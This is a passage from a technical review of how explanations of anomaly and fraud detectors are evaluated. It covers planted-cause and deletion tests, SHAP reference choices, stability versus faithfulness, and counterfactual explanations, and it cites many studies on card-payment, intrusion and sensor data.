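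An explanation method is given only the final record and the detector, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. If the researchers plant both errors equally often, no method can rank the right feature first more than half the time, even if it describes the detector perfectly. More features can help, since a third feature that normally moved with the other two would show which of them had been altered. *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* criticises Takeishi and Kawahara's test on similar grounds, because altering features at random ignores the relations between them.

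A planted cause shows what is wrong with the record, but it affects the score only if the detector reacts to it. Suppose a researcher falsifies the usual spending in a record, but the detector ignores that field. An explanation that omits usual spending would be faithful, but the researcher would mark it wrong.

A method can also do well in a planted-cause test without being faithful to the detector. Tritscher and colleagues describe a method called COIN that never queries the detector. It finds normal records similar to the anomaly, fits a boundary between them and the anomaly, and ranks the features by how much they contribute to the separation. COIN could score very well because it identifies what is abnormal about the record. But it would give the same explanation for every detector that flagged the record, so its score could not be evidence of faithfulness.

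Diop's results for ECOD come close to a real example. ECOD barely distinguished the anomalies with broken correlations from normal records (its detection AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.91 for WAND), yet its explanations ranked the altered features about as well as SHAP's explanations of WAND did. Diop dismisses ECOD's result because the detector would never have flagged those records. By the same reasoning, finding the altered features is not enough to show that an explanation accounts for a high score.

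The auditors' marks raise the same difficulty. In one scheme in the business game, the fraudster created a purchase order by hand and then changed the price or quantity. Orders created by hand also have unusual gaps in their data. A detector could catch the fraud from the empty fields alone, and a faithful explanation would name those fields. If the auditors had marked only the falsified entries, that explanation would lose points.

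DFKI, a German AI research centre, says in its catalogue of evaluation methods that human annotations reflect what people expect, so they usually test whether an explanation is plausible. Using them to test faithfulness assumes that an accurate model must be using the intended reasons.

### Telling a bad explainer from a bad detector

Tritscher and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing detectors that performed well, reasoning that a mismatch with the marks could otherwise come from the detector. They also rejected their most accurate accounting detector because its decisions were erratic, and some accurate image detectors because other researchers had found that they relied on accidental patterns. Those exclusions suggest that a detector that finds anomalies accurately may still do so for the wrong reasons.

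The most direct solution is to use a detector whose reasoning is known, as Antwarg and colleagues did. If the explanation doesn't match that reasoning, the explainer is wrong. DFKI lists other suitable models, including linear models and decision trees. Such detectors tend to be simple, though, and a method that can explain the sum of two numbers may still fail on a network with thousands of weights.

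With a trained detector, the evaluator can score the record before and after altering it. Only the planted feature has changed, so any rise in the score comes from that change. This check needs just two queries, and if the original record is real, the evaluator does not have to invent a reference. The result can then be read together with the explanation:

| | Explanation names the planted feature | Explanation leaves it out |
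|---|---|---|
| **Alteration raised the score** | Consistent with a faithful explanation | Explainer may be at fault, or its reference may differ from the original record |
| **Alteration did not raise the score** | Explanation may reflect the record more than the detector | Explanation may be faithful, and the detector missed the planted cause |

Takeishi and Kawahara's published procedure does not include this check. They report that all their detectors were similarly good at finding anomalies, but that does not show how each one reacted to a particular altered record.

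The evaluator should not give the original record to the explainer. If SHAP used it as the reference, every unaltered feature would have the same value in both records and would get an attribution of 0. SHAP would then find a single planted cause whenever the score changed, so the test would be worthless.

A harder test is to alter several features and measure the effect of each alteration. With three altered features, the evaluator can score all eight combinations of original and altered values. This shows whether each alteration raised the score by itself, only together with another, or not at all. The evaluator can then compare the explanation with these measured effects instead of with a list of altered features, though some of the mixed records may not resemble real data.

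It also helps to include a detector that cannot react to the planted cause, such as one trained without usual spending as an input. If the researcher falsifies usual spending, this detector's score will not change, so SHAP with background rows should give usual spending exactly 0. COIN or SHAP with conditional expectations may still attribute the alert to it.

Testing several explainers on several detectors can help show whether a poor result comes from the explainer or the detector. On one of Takeishi and Kawahara's datasets, KernelSHAP with nearest neighbours scored only 0.09 for all four anomaly scores, while their own method scored between 0.37 and 0.83. The choice of reference probably caused KernelSHAP's low scores. On heart-rhythm data, by contrast, no method scored above 0.19 for DAGMM, although several did much better on the other detectors. Either DAGMM reacted to something other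 than the altered feature, or its score was too complicated for any of the methods to divide among features. Takeishi and Kawahara favour the second explanation. Comparing DAGMM's scores before and after each alteration would help show which is right.

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares explanations of anomalies in industrial sounds with the moments that experts marked as anomalous, and separately tests their faithfulness by checking them against the detector's decisions. The study uses a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a spectrogram (a picture of how a sound's frequencies change over time), and derives the explanations from reconstruction errors and gradients. The results point to a fault in the detector if an explanation matches its decision but highlights the wrong moment, and to a fault in the explainer if the explanation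 highlights the right moment but does not match the decision.

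## Do attributions hold up on real fraud and intrusion alerts?

Nobody knows the right explanation for a real alert in advance, so researchers change the features listed in an explanation and measure how far the score moves. Attributions for fraud and intrusion detectors do far better on this test than random lists of features. But on card payments, the top ten features account for little more than half of the difference between the alert's score and a normal one. Some explanations also pass the test only because they are based on the same assumptions as the test.

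### The deletion test, step by step

A deletion test of one alert works like this:

1. Note the detector's score.
2. Take the *k* features with the largest attributions.
3. Replace them with reference values, such as the medians of the training data, and leave the other features alone.
4. Score the changed record and measure how far the score has moved.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with *k* features picked at random.

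The evaluator then averages the results over many alerts. The random control is needed because replacing almost any feature changes the score a little. A 4% change from replacing the top five features supports the attributions only if replacing five random features changes the score by much less, such as 0.2%.

Testing attributions by replacing feature values can produce unrealistic inputs. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) replaces up to ten features with their training averages and compares the results with those from replacing features in 20 random orders. Of its 47 features, 43 can only be yes or no, so their averages are values that no real shipment has. A fraud detector tested this way might have to score a payment with a value of 0.05 for "new device", a feature that is always 0 or 1 in real payments.

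### When the test and the explanation share a reference

With the average record as its reference, SHAP attributes the example payment's entire score of 21.05 to the amount and none of it to usual spending. If an evaluator also replaces features with their averages, replacing the amount lowers the score to 0 and replacing usual spending doesn't change it. Replacing a randomly chosen feature lowers the score by 10.53 on average, so the explanation does twice as well as this random control, which is the best possible result.

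But the alert would not have fired if usual spending had been 2. The test never uses that value, so it cannot detect that the explanation omits usual spending. SHAP with conditional expectations attributes 7.53 to usual spending, but it would get the same score because the test uses only the ranking of features and both explanations rank the amount first. If the test took its replacement values from a big spender's typical payment, both explanations would fail completely.

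This circularity follows from how SHAP is calculated. SHAP averages several comparisons. One, with a weight of 1/*d* for *d* features, is between the full record and the record without the feature in question. A deletion test that replaces only that feature, using the same reference, repeats this comparison. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, all of SHAP's comparisons give the same result, so the test only recalculates the attribution and SHAP is bound to pass.

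Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that even for a linear model, the choice of replacement determines which attribution methods do best. Suppose a score is the amount plus three times the number of recent purchases, and a payment has an amount of 10 and two recent purchases. Replacing each value with zero changes the score by 10 for the amount and 6 for the purchases, so the amount should rank first. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes it by 0.5 and 1.5, so the purchases should rank first. Zeros therefore favour methods that multiply a feature's value by its weight, while noise favours methods that report only the weight.

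The same researchers compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, and the ranking changed greatly depending on what replaced the pixels. Rankings changed much less in the reverse test, which starts with every pixel replaced and restores the most important ones first. But 80% of the score in that test came from images far from any real picture. Whatever the replacement, the methods that did well were the ones that most quickly made the image look normal to the classifier.

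### An isolation forest on card payments

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) ran a deletion test on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions. Ozechi trained an isolation forest with 376 features on the earliest 60% of the transactions, then explained its scores in four later periods of 59,054 transactions each.

The explanations came from ExIFFI, which computes attributions from the trees without querying the detector again. At each split on a record's path, it divides the number of training records before the split by the number that went the same way as the record, and credits the ratio to the feature used. In the small tree from the TreeSHAP example, a split on the amount reduced 16 payments to 4, and a split on usual spending reduced those 4 to 1. ExIFFI would give both features a credit of 4, whereas TreeSHAP gave the amount almost twice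 as much as usual spending.

When Ozechi replaced the top feature with its training median, the score moved 23.8 times as much as when he replaced a random feature. The ratio fell to 12.2 when he replaced 20 features, because a larger random selection is more likely to include a feature that affects the score.

These ratios show that ExIFFI's rankings carry information about the detector, but the random control is easy to beat. Replacing a feature with its median changes nothing if the record already has the median value, and many of a typical transaction's 376 features may be close to theirs. ExIFFI ranks features higher if they separated the record from others, so it tends to pick features with unusual values. Ozechi did not test a list of the features furthest from their medians, made without using the detector, which might also have beaten random selection by a wide margin.

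The absolute effects were small. Replacing the top five features changed the score by about 3.5% in the first period. This figure is hard to interpret, because an isolation forest gives even ordinary records a score well above zero. Ozechi also does not report how much of the gap in score between an alert and a typical transaction the five features account for, or how many alerts their replacement would cancel. His measure counts a rise in the score as a success as well as a fall.

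The top five features also received only 18% of the total attribution. ExIFFI gives every split a credit of at least 1, even if the split hardly isolated the record, so more than 360 of the 376 features received some credit.

Ozechi and Diop used explainers that work differently, which may be why Ozechi's result seems to conflict with Diop's finding that an isolation forest's explanations were no better than chance. Diop's version ignores how many records each split removes. In a group of 16 records, ExIFFI would give a credit of 16 to a split that separates the record from the other 15, but only 1.07 to one that removes a single other record.

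The tests also differed, since Diop looked for planted causes. But the difference between the explainers probably matters more, because Diop's version also scored close to zero on a deletion test. Running both explainers on both tests would settle which difference matters more.

### Does an explanation expire?

Ozechi mainly asked whether explanations stay faithful as the data change. In each later period, 54% to 70% of the features had a significantly different distribution from the training period. Two further tests detected no change in how the features related to fraud.

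For the unchanged model, the effect of replacing the top five features fell by 9.1% over the four periods, from 3.49% of the score to 3.17%. The detector also got worse. Its F1 score, which combines missed frauds and false alarms into one number, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Ozechi concludes that faithfulness declines under drift and that banks should monitor it separately from accuracy.

The monitoring advice is sensible, but drift may not have caused the decline. Ozechi also trained a separate forest on each later period. For the forest trained on the fourth period, the effect was 5.6% smaller in that period than in the first. Distance from the training data cannot explain why the effect was weakest on the transactions the forest had learned from.

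Another possibility is that scores in the later periods depended on more features. Judging by how evenly the attributions were spread, the unchanged model relied on the equivalent of 206 features in the first period and 222 in the last. If its scores did depend on more features, changing five of them would have moved the scores less, even if the attributions had picked the five most important ones.

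Ozechi also tested whether old explanations apply to new models. For each period, he retrained the forest on all the data up to that point, then replaced the features in the original forest's explanations. This moved the new forest's scores 72% to 77% as far as they moved when he replaced the features in its own explanations. The old explanations still did about 14 to 16 times better than random features, and the gap did not widen over time.

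So an old explanation is still partly right after retraining, but it is a poor substitute for a new one. More often, an auditor will need to explain an old alert after the bank has replaced the detector. Running the explainer on the current model would not show why the old one raised the alert, so the bank needs to keep the old version.

### Four detectors and a reversed conclusion

*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026) compares explanations for four kinds of detector on the same card data. One is XGBoost, a widely used version of gradient boosting. The other three are neural networks: an LSTM and a Transformer, both designed for sequences, and a graph network, which passes information between linked transactions.

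The study's first version, from April 2026, measured how much the overall ranking of features changed across 30 random samples of 200 transactions. It used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. XGBoost scored 0.99, the Transformer 0.51 and the LSTM 0.50. The paper concluded that XGBoost's explanations were stable enough for the documentation that US bank supervisors expect, and it advised caution with the LSTM's.

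The graph network scored a perfect 1 for repeatability and also counted as suitable for documentation. But its explanations ranked 64 quantities inside the network instead of features of the transaction, and these would mean nothing to an auditor. Masking the top five lowered the predicted probability by only 0.06.

In December, Uddin published a revised version and withdrew the conclusion about the LSTM. The new LSTM reads a card's earlier transactions, which the old one did not. Uddin also changed the explainer for the neural networks to Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many background records.

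The main measure of stability is now how similarly three copies of a detector, trained from different random starting points, rank the features. The LSTM is the most stable of the four detectors by this measure. The change of measure can't fully explain the LSTM's improvement, because it also scores 0.99 when Uddin resamples the transactions much as in April. So the earlier instability came at least partly from the particular network and explainer, and was not a general property of LSTMs.

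The revised study also has a more informative replacement test. Uddin computed attributions for every detector on the same 1,000 frauds and 1,000 legitimate transactions, then replaced the top ten of 445 features with values from randomly chosen training records. He reports the resulting change as a share of the change from replacing all the features, which avoids the problem of interpreting Ozechi's percentages. The table gives these shares for the frauds and two measures of stability.

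| Detector | Share of effect removed with top ten features | Agreement across retrained copies | Overlap of top ten after 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Transformer | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Graph network | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Ten random features accounted for only 2% to 3% of the effect, so the attributions identify features that matter to each detector. But even for XGBoost, the top ten features account for only about half of the effect, whether Uddin removes those ten or keeps only them.

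The random training records used as replacements resemble the background records of Expected Gradients. Any advantage from this similarity should have gone to the neural networks, so it probably does not explain XGBoost's lead. But a detector that spreads its score over hundreds of features will get a low result on this test however good its explanations are. To distinguish this from poor explanations, an evaluator would need to know how much of the effect the best possible ten features could remove.

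Adding noise equal to 1% of each continuous feature's standard deviation changed about two of the ten features in a typical XGBoost explanation, and almost none in the other models' explanations. XGBoost's explanations may still be just as faithful, because a tree-based detector can score nearly identical payments for different reasons.

The three retrained copies all learned from the same data, so the retraining figures do not show what happens when a bank retrains on new transactions. Ozechi's test of old explanations is closer to that situation.

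### Intrusion alerts from a university and a staged attack

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) used 60 days of real alerts from the security centre of Tallinn University of Technology. Suricata, a rule-based system, had raised the alerts, and the researchers trained an LSTM to separate the important ones from the irrelevant ones. The explanations therefore account for how the LSTM classified an alert, not for why Suricata raised it.

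They explained 2,000 alerts with four methods. One of these, DeepLIFT, compares a network's internal activity on an alert with its activity on a reference record and traces the differences back to the input features. In the main test of faithfulness, they replaced random groups of features and measured the correlation between each group's combined attributions and the change in the output. In a second test, monotonicity, they added features in order of importance and checked whether the output moved steadily.

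| Method | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Monotonicity (high is good) | Sensitivity to small changes (low is stable) | Share of analysts' features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.0008 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.18 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT ranked first on all four measures, so it is a reasonable choice for this network, though the result may not hold for other detectors. The order of the other methods depends on the measure. For example, Integrated Gradients ranks last by correlation but second by monotonicity.

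The gap between DeepLIFT and SHAP is also odd, because the researchers used DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP that extends DeepLIFT by averaging over background records. The two methods might differ mainly because of their references, one of which may have been closer to the replacement values in the test. The paper does not give the values, so readers cannot check this.

The last column compares the explanations with five features that the centre's analysts considered important. This comparison measures plausibility, although Kalakoti and colleagues call it reliability and treat the match as validation. One of the five features is an outlier label from another algorithm, so an explanation that includes it leaves that label unexplained.

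Some intrusion detectors analyse a graph of a computer's activity, in which each link is an event, such as a process opening a file or starting another process. In *PROVEX*, Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025) added explanations to one such detector, KAIROS. They tested it on data from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which included an attack on a web server.

The explanation's top link was the web server starting a command shell. Removing it lowered the anomaly score by 78% and cancelled the alert. Removing the second or third link on its own lowered the score by 52% or 41%, respectively, and also cancelled the alert. Removing each of two low-ranked links changed the score by only 3% and 1%. Checking whether the alert disappears is more useful to an analyst than measuring the score change alone.

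The three large falls add up to 171%, so the effects of the links overlap. The alert depended on all three, so listing only the first in a report would omit two equally necessary links. Removing an event can also produce an impossible record. For example, removing the top link leaves a shell in the log that nothing started.

Across the explained events, removing the named links lowered the model's output by 0.82 on average, and keeping only those links lowered it by 0.15. These results are strong but come from one attack on one machine, with no random control. Dhanuka and Rastogi also noticed that standard explainers could select different links after a slight change in their starting values.

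### Why stability is not evidence of faithfulness

An explainer can be stable because its output depends little on the detector. Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*. They explained StrGNN, a detector that flags unusual links in a changing network. Their data were messages between 1,899 users, with artificial anomalies added.

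Their own method, X-StrGNN, trains one explainer network on many links, then uses it to explain any new alert in under a millisecond. They compared it with three other methods and with a simpler version trained only to find links that were enough to reproduce the detector's decision. The faithfulness score in the table combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Stability is the correlation between the rankings before and after a small change to the input.

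| Method | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Explainer network, simpler training | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| X-StrGNN | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Slope multiplied by input value | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Separate search for each alert | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The simpler explainer network was very stable but hardly more faithful than a random ranking. The two most faithful methods were much less stable. X-StrGNN fell in between, but its faithfulness varied so much between training runs that its lead over the simpler network is uncertain.

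Another check suggests that the stability comes from the explainer network. When Nekka and colleagues gave the detector random weights, X-StrGNN's rankings still had a correlation of 0.27 with the original ones. They explain that the explainer network keeps its own trained weights, so it still produces orderly rankings. They nevertheless recommend stability as a basis for trust, because an analyst can expect the same explanation from one day to the next. This consistency is useful in practice, but an explanation can be consistent and still be wrong.

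The Tallinn results also support this. LIME was by far the least stable of the four methods but had a higher faithfulness correlation than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. An explainer can also be repeatable because of how it makes its queries, as with the standard version of LIME that lost its perfect scores under protocol rules.

A stable explanation also does not show that an alert is justified. In an exploratory analysis, Uddin found that the LSTM's explanations were more repeatable for transactions the detector had flagged, whether they were frauds or false alarms.

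### When explanation methods agree

For a similar reason, agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are faithful, because they can all miss the same feature's influence. With the average record as the reference, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both assign 0 to the example payment's usual spending. Integrated Gradients does so because usual spending does not change along the line from the average record to the payment. Multiplying the slope by the value also gives 0, because the value is 0. All three methods agree and give the same answer on every run, yet they miss the role of usual spending.

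Disagreement is more informative when two methods are supposed to calculate the same thing. In the April version of the card study, Uddin compared two ways of estimating SHAP values for the same LSTM, DeepExplainer and KernelSHAP. Their feature rankings had a correlation of only 0.49. Either at least one estimate was poor or the two used different references. Either way, a bank could change its stated reasons just by switching software.

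It is less informative when the methods have different aims, as the three versions of SHAP do. Averaging their attributions would hide the choice of reference without making the result more faithful.

Comparing explanations across detectors tests whether the explanations agree, not whether they are faithful, because two detectors can flag the same transaction for different reasons. In April, the feature rankings for the LSTM, the Transformer and XGBoost had correlations close to zero, while in December the correlations between detectors ranged from 0.50 to 0.96.

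Uddin tried to improve detection by using the agreement between the LSTM's and XGBoost's explanations to adjust each detector's weight on each transaction. The combined detector did no better than simpler combinations. When the two detectors disagreed about a transaction, XGBoost was more likely to be right if their explanations were closer, but the method was designed to shift weight towards the LSTM in those cases.

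## Do counterfactual explanations say what drove the alert?

In a deletion test, the evaluator decides beforehand what will replace each feature. A counterfactual explanation is found by searching over replacement values for the nearest version of the record that would not have raised the alert. Anyone who can query the detector can check this by submitting that version once. The check confirms only that this change would have cancelled the alert, and other changes might have worked as well.

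### The smallest change that clears the threshold

For a record *x*, a score *s* and an alert threshold *t*, the search looks for a changed record *x′* that solves

minimise distance(*x*, *x′*), subject to *s*(*x′*) ≤ *t* and *x′* being plausible

A counterfactual is valid if it scores below the alert threshold. Proximity measures how close it is to the original record, and sparsity measures how few features it changes. It is plausible if a record like it could turn up in real data. Many programs minimise the score plus a multiple of the distance from the original record, instead of requiring the score to fall below the threshold. Such a search can stop at a record that would still raise an alert, so researchers report validity as the share of attempts that produce a valid counterfactual.

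The running payment has an amount of 2, usual spending of 0 and a score of 21.05, against a threshold of 9.21. At least three small changes would cancel the alert:

| Change | New amount | New usual spending | New score | Straight-line distance | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the amount | 1.32 | 0 | 9.17 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Raise usual spending | 2 | 0.81 | 9.16 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
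| Change both | 1.61 | 0.33 | 9.18 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

### Changing the outcome and sharing out the score

With the average record as its reference, SHAP attributed all 21.05 points to the amount and none to usual spending. But raising usual spending to 0.81 would have cancelled the alert. Both results are correct because, with that reference, SHAP never ran the detector with usual spending at 0.81.

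SHAP divides the whole score, so more credit for one feature means less for the other. A counterfactual only has to remove the 11.84 points above the threshold, and changing either feature alone can be enough.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a feature can also have a large attribution and no effect on the alert. Suppose a new device adds 10 to a fraud score, a foreign card adds another 30 but only if the device is new, and the alert threshold is 9. Compared with a known device and a domestic card, the Shapley values are 25 for the device and 15 for the card. But with a domestic card, the score would have been 10, which is still above the threshold, so the alert would still have fired.

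Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation as a set of features whose removal changes the decision, and which contains no smaller set that would do the same. For example, they suggest "removing" the location of a card payment by replacing it with the cardholder's home country. Using a single replacement value shortens the search, but if removing a feature means setting it to its average, usual spending can never appear in the explanation for the payment in our running example.

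Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how much feature attributions and counterfactuals differ. For 200 records from each of three income and credit datasets, they searched for counterfactuals while allowing only one highly ranked feature to change. On German credit data with 20 features, changing any one of the top three features from SHAP or LIME produced fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often fewer than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced them almost every time.

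That comparison favours the lower-ranked features, because the search could change 17 of them at once. But for some records, changing all three top features still did not change the decision. An attribution list is therefore a poor guide to what would have changed a decision, at least for these classifiers. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the two approaches can be equivalent, but only under certain conditions and after modifying both.

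Readers may also infer too much from a correct counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who assumes that the suggested changes will still work when she is two years older, and that a further rise in income can only help. Both assumptions can fail with a complex model, and even with the simple detector in the running example. Raising usual spending above 2.79 would bring the alert back, because the payment would then be too small for that level of spending. Lowering the amount to 1.32 would fail if usual spending had meanwhile fallen to −0.1, because the score would be 10.47. A bank could keep customers from assuming that further increases always help by printing the range of usual spending that works, 0.81 to 2.79, instead of a single value.

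### How the search works on different detectors

An autoencoder's anomaly score changes smoothly with its input, so a program can search for a counterfactual by gradient descent. Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, did this for sensor readings from a water-pump test rig and a truck. An unrestricted search tends to adjust every signal a little, which hides the source of the problem, so they let the search change only the signals with persistently large reconstruction errors. They compared the result with an unrestricted search and with using the autoencoder's reconstruction as the counterfactual.

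| Data | Explanation | Validity (high is good) | Share of signals changed (low is good) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.246 |
| Pump | Search over all signals | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.214 |
| Pump | Search over selected signals | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.150 |
| Truck | Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.140 |
| Truck | Search over all signals | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.200 |
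| Truck | Search over selected signals | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.156 |

Selecting signals made the explanations much shorter, but a third of the counterfactuals for the pump data would still have raised an alert. The search found valid counterfactuals for 68% of the genuine pump anomalies and 68% of the false alarms, so finding one is no evidence that an alert is justified.

One of the truck faults resembles the running payment example. Two signals normally had a correlation of 0.99, but one had gone flat. Changing only the flat signal restored the correlation to 0.93, and the researchers concluded that its sensor was broken. But the reconstruction errors had singled out that signal before the search began. They cannot do this for the payment, because the simple linear autoencoder described earlier reconstructs it as (1, 1), with equal errors for both features. That reconstruction is also a valid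 counterfactual, with a score of only 1.05, but it changes both values and so does not show which one was wrong.

*AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue et al., 2024) also selects where to make changes before searching for new values. The method works on detectors whose score is a sum of scores for individual features, plus an optional extra term. It marks the features with high scores and fills in new values for them using a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into realistic data. Each step steers the result towards four goals: the total score should fall, the marked features should become less anomalous, the other features should stay similar, and those other features should not become noticeably more anomalous.

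On three sets of industrial sensor data, an average of 95% of these repairs scored as normal, compared with 3% for the same kind of diffusion model without the nudging. Much of that gap is expected because the nudging lowers the score that the test checks. Still, the 3% result shows that a model trained to generate normal data will not reliably produce data that a particular detector scores as normal.

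Counterfactuals can be harder to find for tabular detectors. The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its neighbours. A score near 1 is normal, and a common threshold is 1.5. A small change to the record can give it different neighbours and make the score jump, so a program cannot rely only on the score's gradient to find a counterfactual.

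Amico, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *DCFO*, divide the space into regions in which the relevant neighbours stay the same and the score is smooth. The program finds the nearest solution using the current region's neighbours. If that solution lies in another region, it starts again from there. The researchers compared this with three alternatives on 50 datasets:

| Method | Average validity |
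|---|---|
| DCFO | 1.00 |
| Move the record to its nearest normal neighbour | 0.88 |
| Baycon, a general-purpose search | 0.84 |
| EACE, a genetic algorithm designed for outliers | 0.38 |

Even copying a normal record sometimes failed, because LOF recalculates the density around the new position. Two popular methods for classifiers, DiCE and FACE, found no valid counterfactuals. When the researchers barred changes to up to half the features, chosen at random, DCFO's validity fell to 0.87 and Baycon's to 0.73. DCFO's advantage relies on how LOF works, so it does not carry over to a detector that a bank can only query.

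Holding some features fixed makes sense when advising customers, who cannot change their age or spending history, but it is risky in an audit. If a bank held usual spending fixed, every counterfactual for the example payment would change only the amount, even though the detector responded to both.

In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) trained a network to produce several different counterfactuals for each anomalous image. In one test, an image was normal if its digit was red or was a 1. The network turned a green 7 into either a green 1 or a red 7. A heatmap, which marks the pixels that look anomalous, highlighted the 7's horizontal bar but did not indicate the colour.

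The validity test measured how well the detector's score separated the counterfactuals from normal images, so an AUC of 0.5 is ideal. For two accurate detectors, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.56 on photographs and coloured digits with a single normal class, but between 0.72 and 0.82 on plain digits. A good validity result means little unless the detector works. A third detector, DSVDD, scored close to the ideal on the photographs, at 0.55, but its AUC for separating real anomalies from normal photographs was also 0.55, so returning each anomaly unchanged would have done about as well.

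### Starting from a record unlike the data

A counterfactual for a classifier can be close to the original record and still be unrealistic, for instance because it ignores correlations between features. To avoid this, *P2CE* (2026) runs each candidate through an isolation forest and discards outliers. This check might seem unnecessary with an anomaly detector, since the search already lowers the record's anomaly score.

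But the search starts where the detector had little or no training data, so its scores there may be unreliable. Lowering the anomaly score can then lead to a record that the detector wrongly accepts, as happened with the wire mesh images of Tritscher and colleagues. *ExDBSCAN* (2026) notes that in tabular data, a lower score does not guarantee that the record has joined a cluster of normal records. A second detector of a different type could catch some of these cases, though it would miss others.

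The search also stops as soon as the score falls below the alert threshold. In the running example, a counterfactual just below the threshold is still more unusual than almost 99% of normal payments. Amico and colleagues suggest aiming for a lower score, such as 1.25 when the threshold is 1.5.

A stricter target can change the reason a counterfactual gives as well as the size of the change it requires. If the bank required a counterfactual to score no more than 1.39, the median for normal payments, the amount would have to fall to 0.51. Raising usual spending would no longer work, because a payment of 2 scores at least 4 whatever the customer usually spends. The stricter counterfactual describes an ordinary payment better, but it explains less about why this one crossed the threshold.

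Explicit rules can exclude impossible records. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which covers money-laundering alerts, a language model proposes a limited number of edits and the system rejects negative amounts and inconsistent timestamps. Such rules still allow unlikely combinations of values. According to the survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), this problem is particularly difficult with several time series, because a realistic counterfactual has to preserve the correlations between them.

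An unrealistic counterfactual is useless to a customer, but it can still reveal something true and important about the detector. Liznerski and colleagues trained one classifier with only blue digits as examples of anomalies. Its counterfactuals for digits of other colours did not look normal, which suggested that it had mostly learned to treat blue as anomalous. Its AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.98 for a detector trained on more varied examples, supported this. Filtering out all implausible counterfactuals would have removed this evidence of the classifier's flaw.

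### One alert, many counterfactuals

Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a card payment made at a casino abroad by someone who does not usually gamble. The system might have let the payment through if it had been made at home, or if it had been an ordinary purchase. A bank that reports only one of these reasons has selected it itself, because the detector's decision does not single out either one.

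The choice of counterfactual often depends on the distance measure. In the running example, the best counterfactual under straight-line distance changes both the payment amount and usual spending. If distance is the sum of the changes, the best counterfactual lowers only the amount. If each unit of change in the amount counts one and a half times as much as a unit of usual spending, the best counterfactual raises only usual spending. All three measures are reasonable, and the detector is the same in each case.

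This freedom also makes selective reporting hard to detect. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) found that ordinary variation between valid counterfactuals often exceeded the effect of deliberate selection on proximity, plausibility and sparsity. Even an auditor with full access to the procedure could struggle to identify deliberate selection. The paper recommends standard, reproducible procedures rather than trying to catch selection afterwards. For a bank, this would mean fixing the distance measure, the features that may change and the random seed before any alert comes in.

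Another response is to show several counterfactuals. *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2022) proposes this for sensor data, partly because a varied set shows more of the boundary between normal and anomalous. DCFO can also return several, each from a different region. In the running payment example, an analyst who saw both single-feature changes would learn that the amount and usual spending do not fit each other, which neither change shows by itself. But a longer list also gives a fraudster more to learn from.

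### After the detector is retrained

A customer may act on a counterfactual weeks later, after the bank has updated its detector. Suppose retraining raises the correlation in the running example from 0.90 to 0.92 and the threshold stays the same. The payment with an amount of 1.32 now scores 11.34 and the one with usual spending of 0.81 scores 10.91, so both would raise alerts.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested how often counterfactuals for neural-network classifiers still work after the model changes. They generated counterfactuals for five networks on each of four tabular datasets, then checked them against 200 changed versions of each network. The changes included retraining on resampled data, adding new data, and using a different architecture. When the search made no allowance for retraining, between 52% and 68% of the counterfactuals still worked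 on average, depending on the dataset. Yet even resampling, the most disruptive kind of change, altered only about 5% of the networks' predictions. Counterfactuals fail more often than ordinary predictions change because the search places them close to the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary can reverse the prediction.

Some methods place counterfactuals further from the boundary. RobX kept nearly all its counterfactuals valid, but on home-equity credit data its changes were at least 2.2 times as large as those from the standard search. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes this trade-off between validity and size of change adjustable, by setting how strongly a group of models must favour the new outcome.

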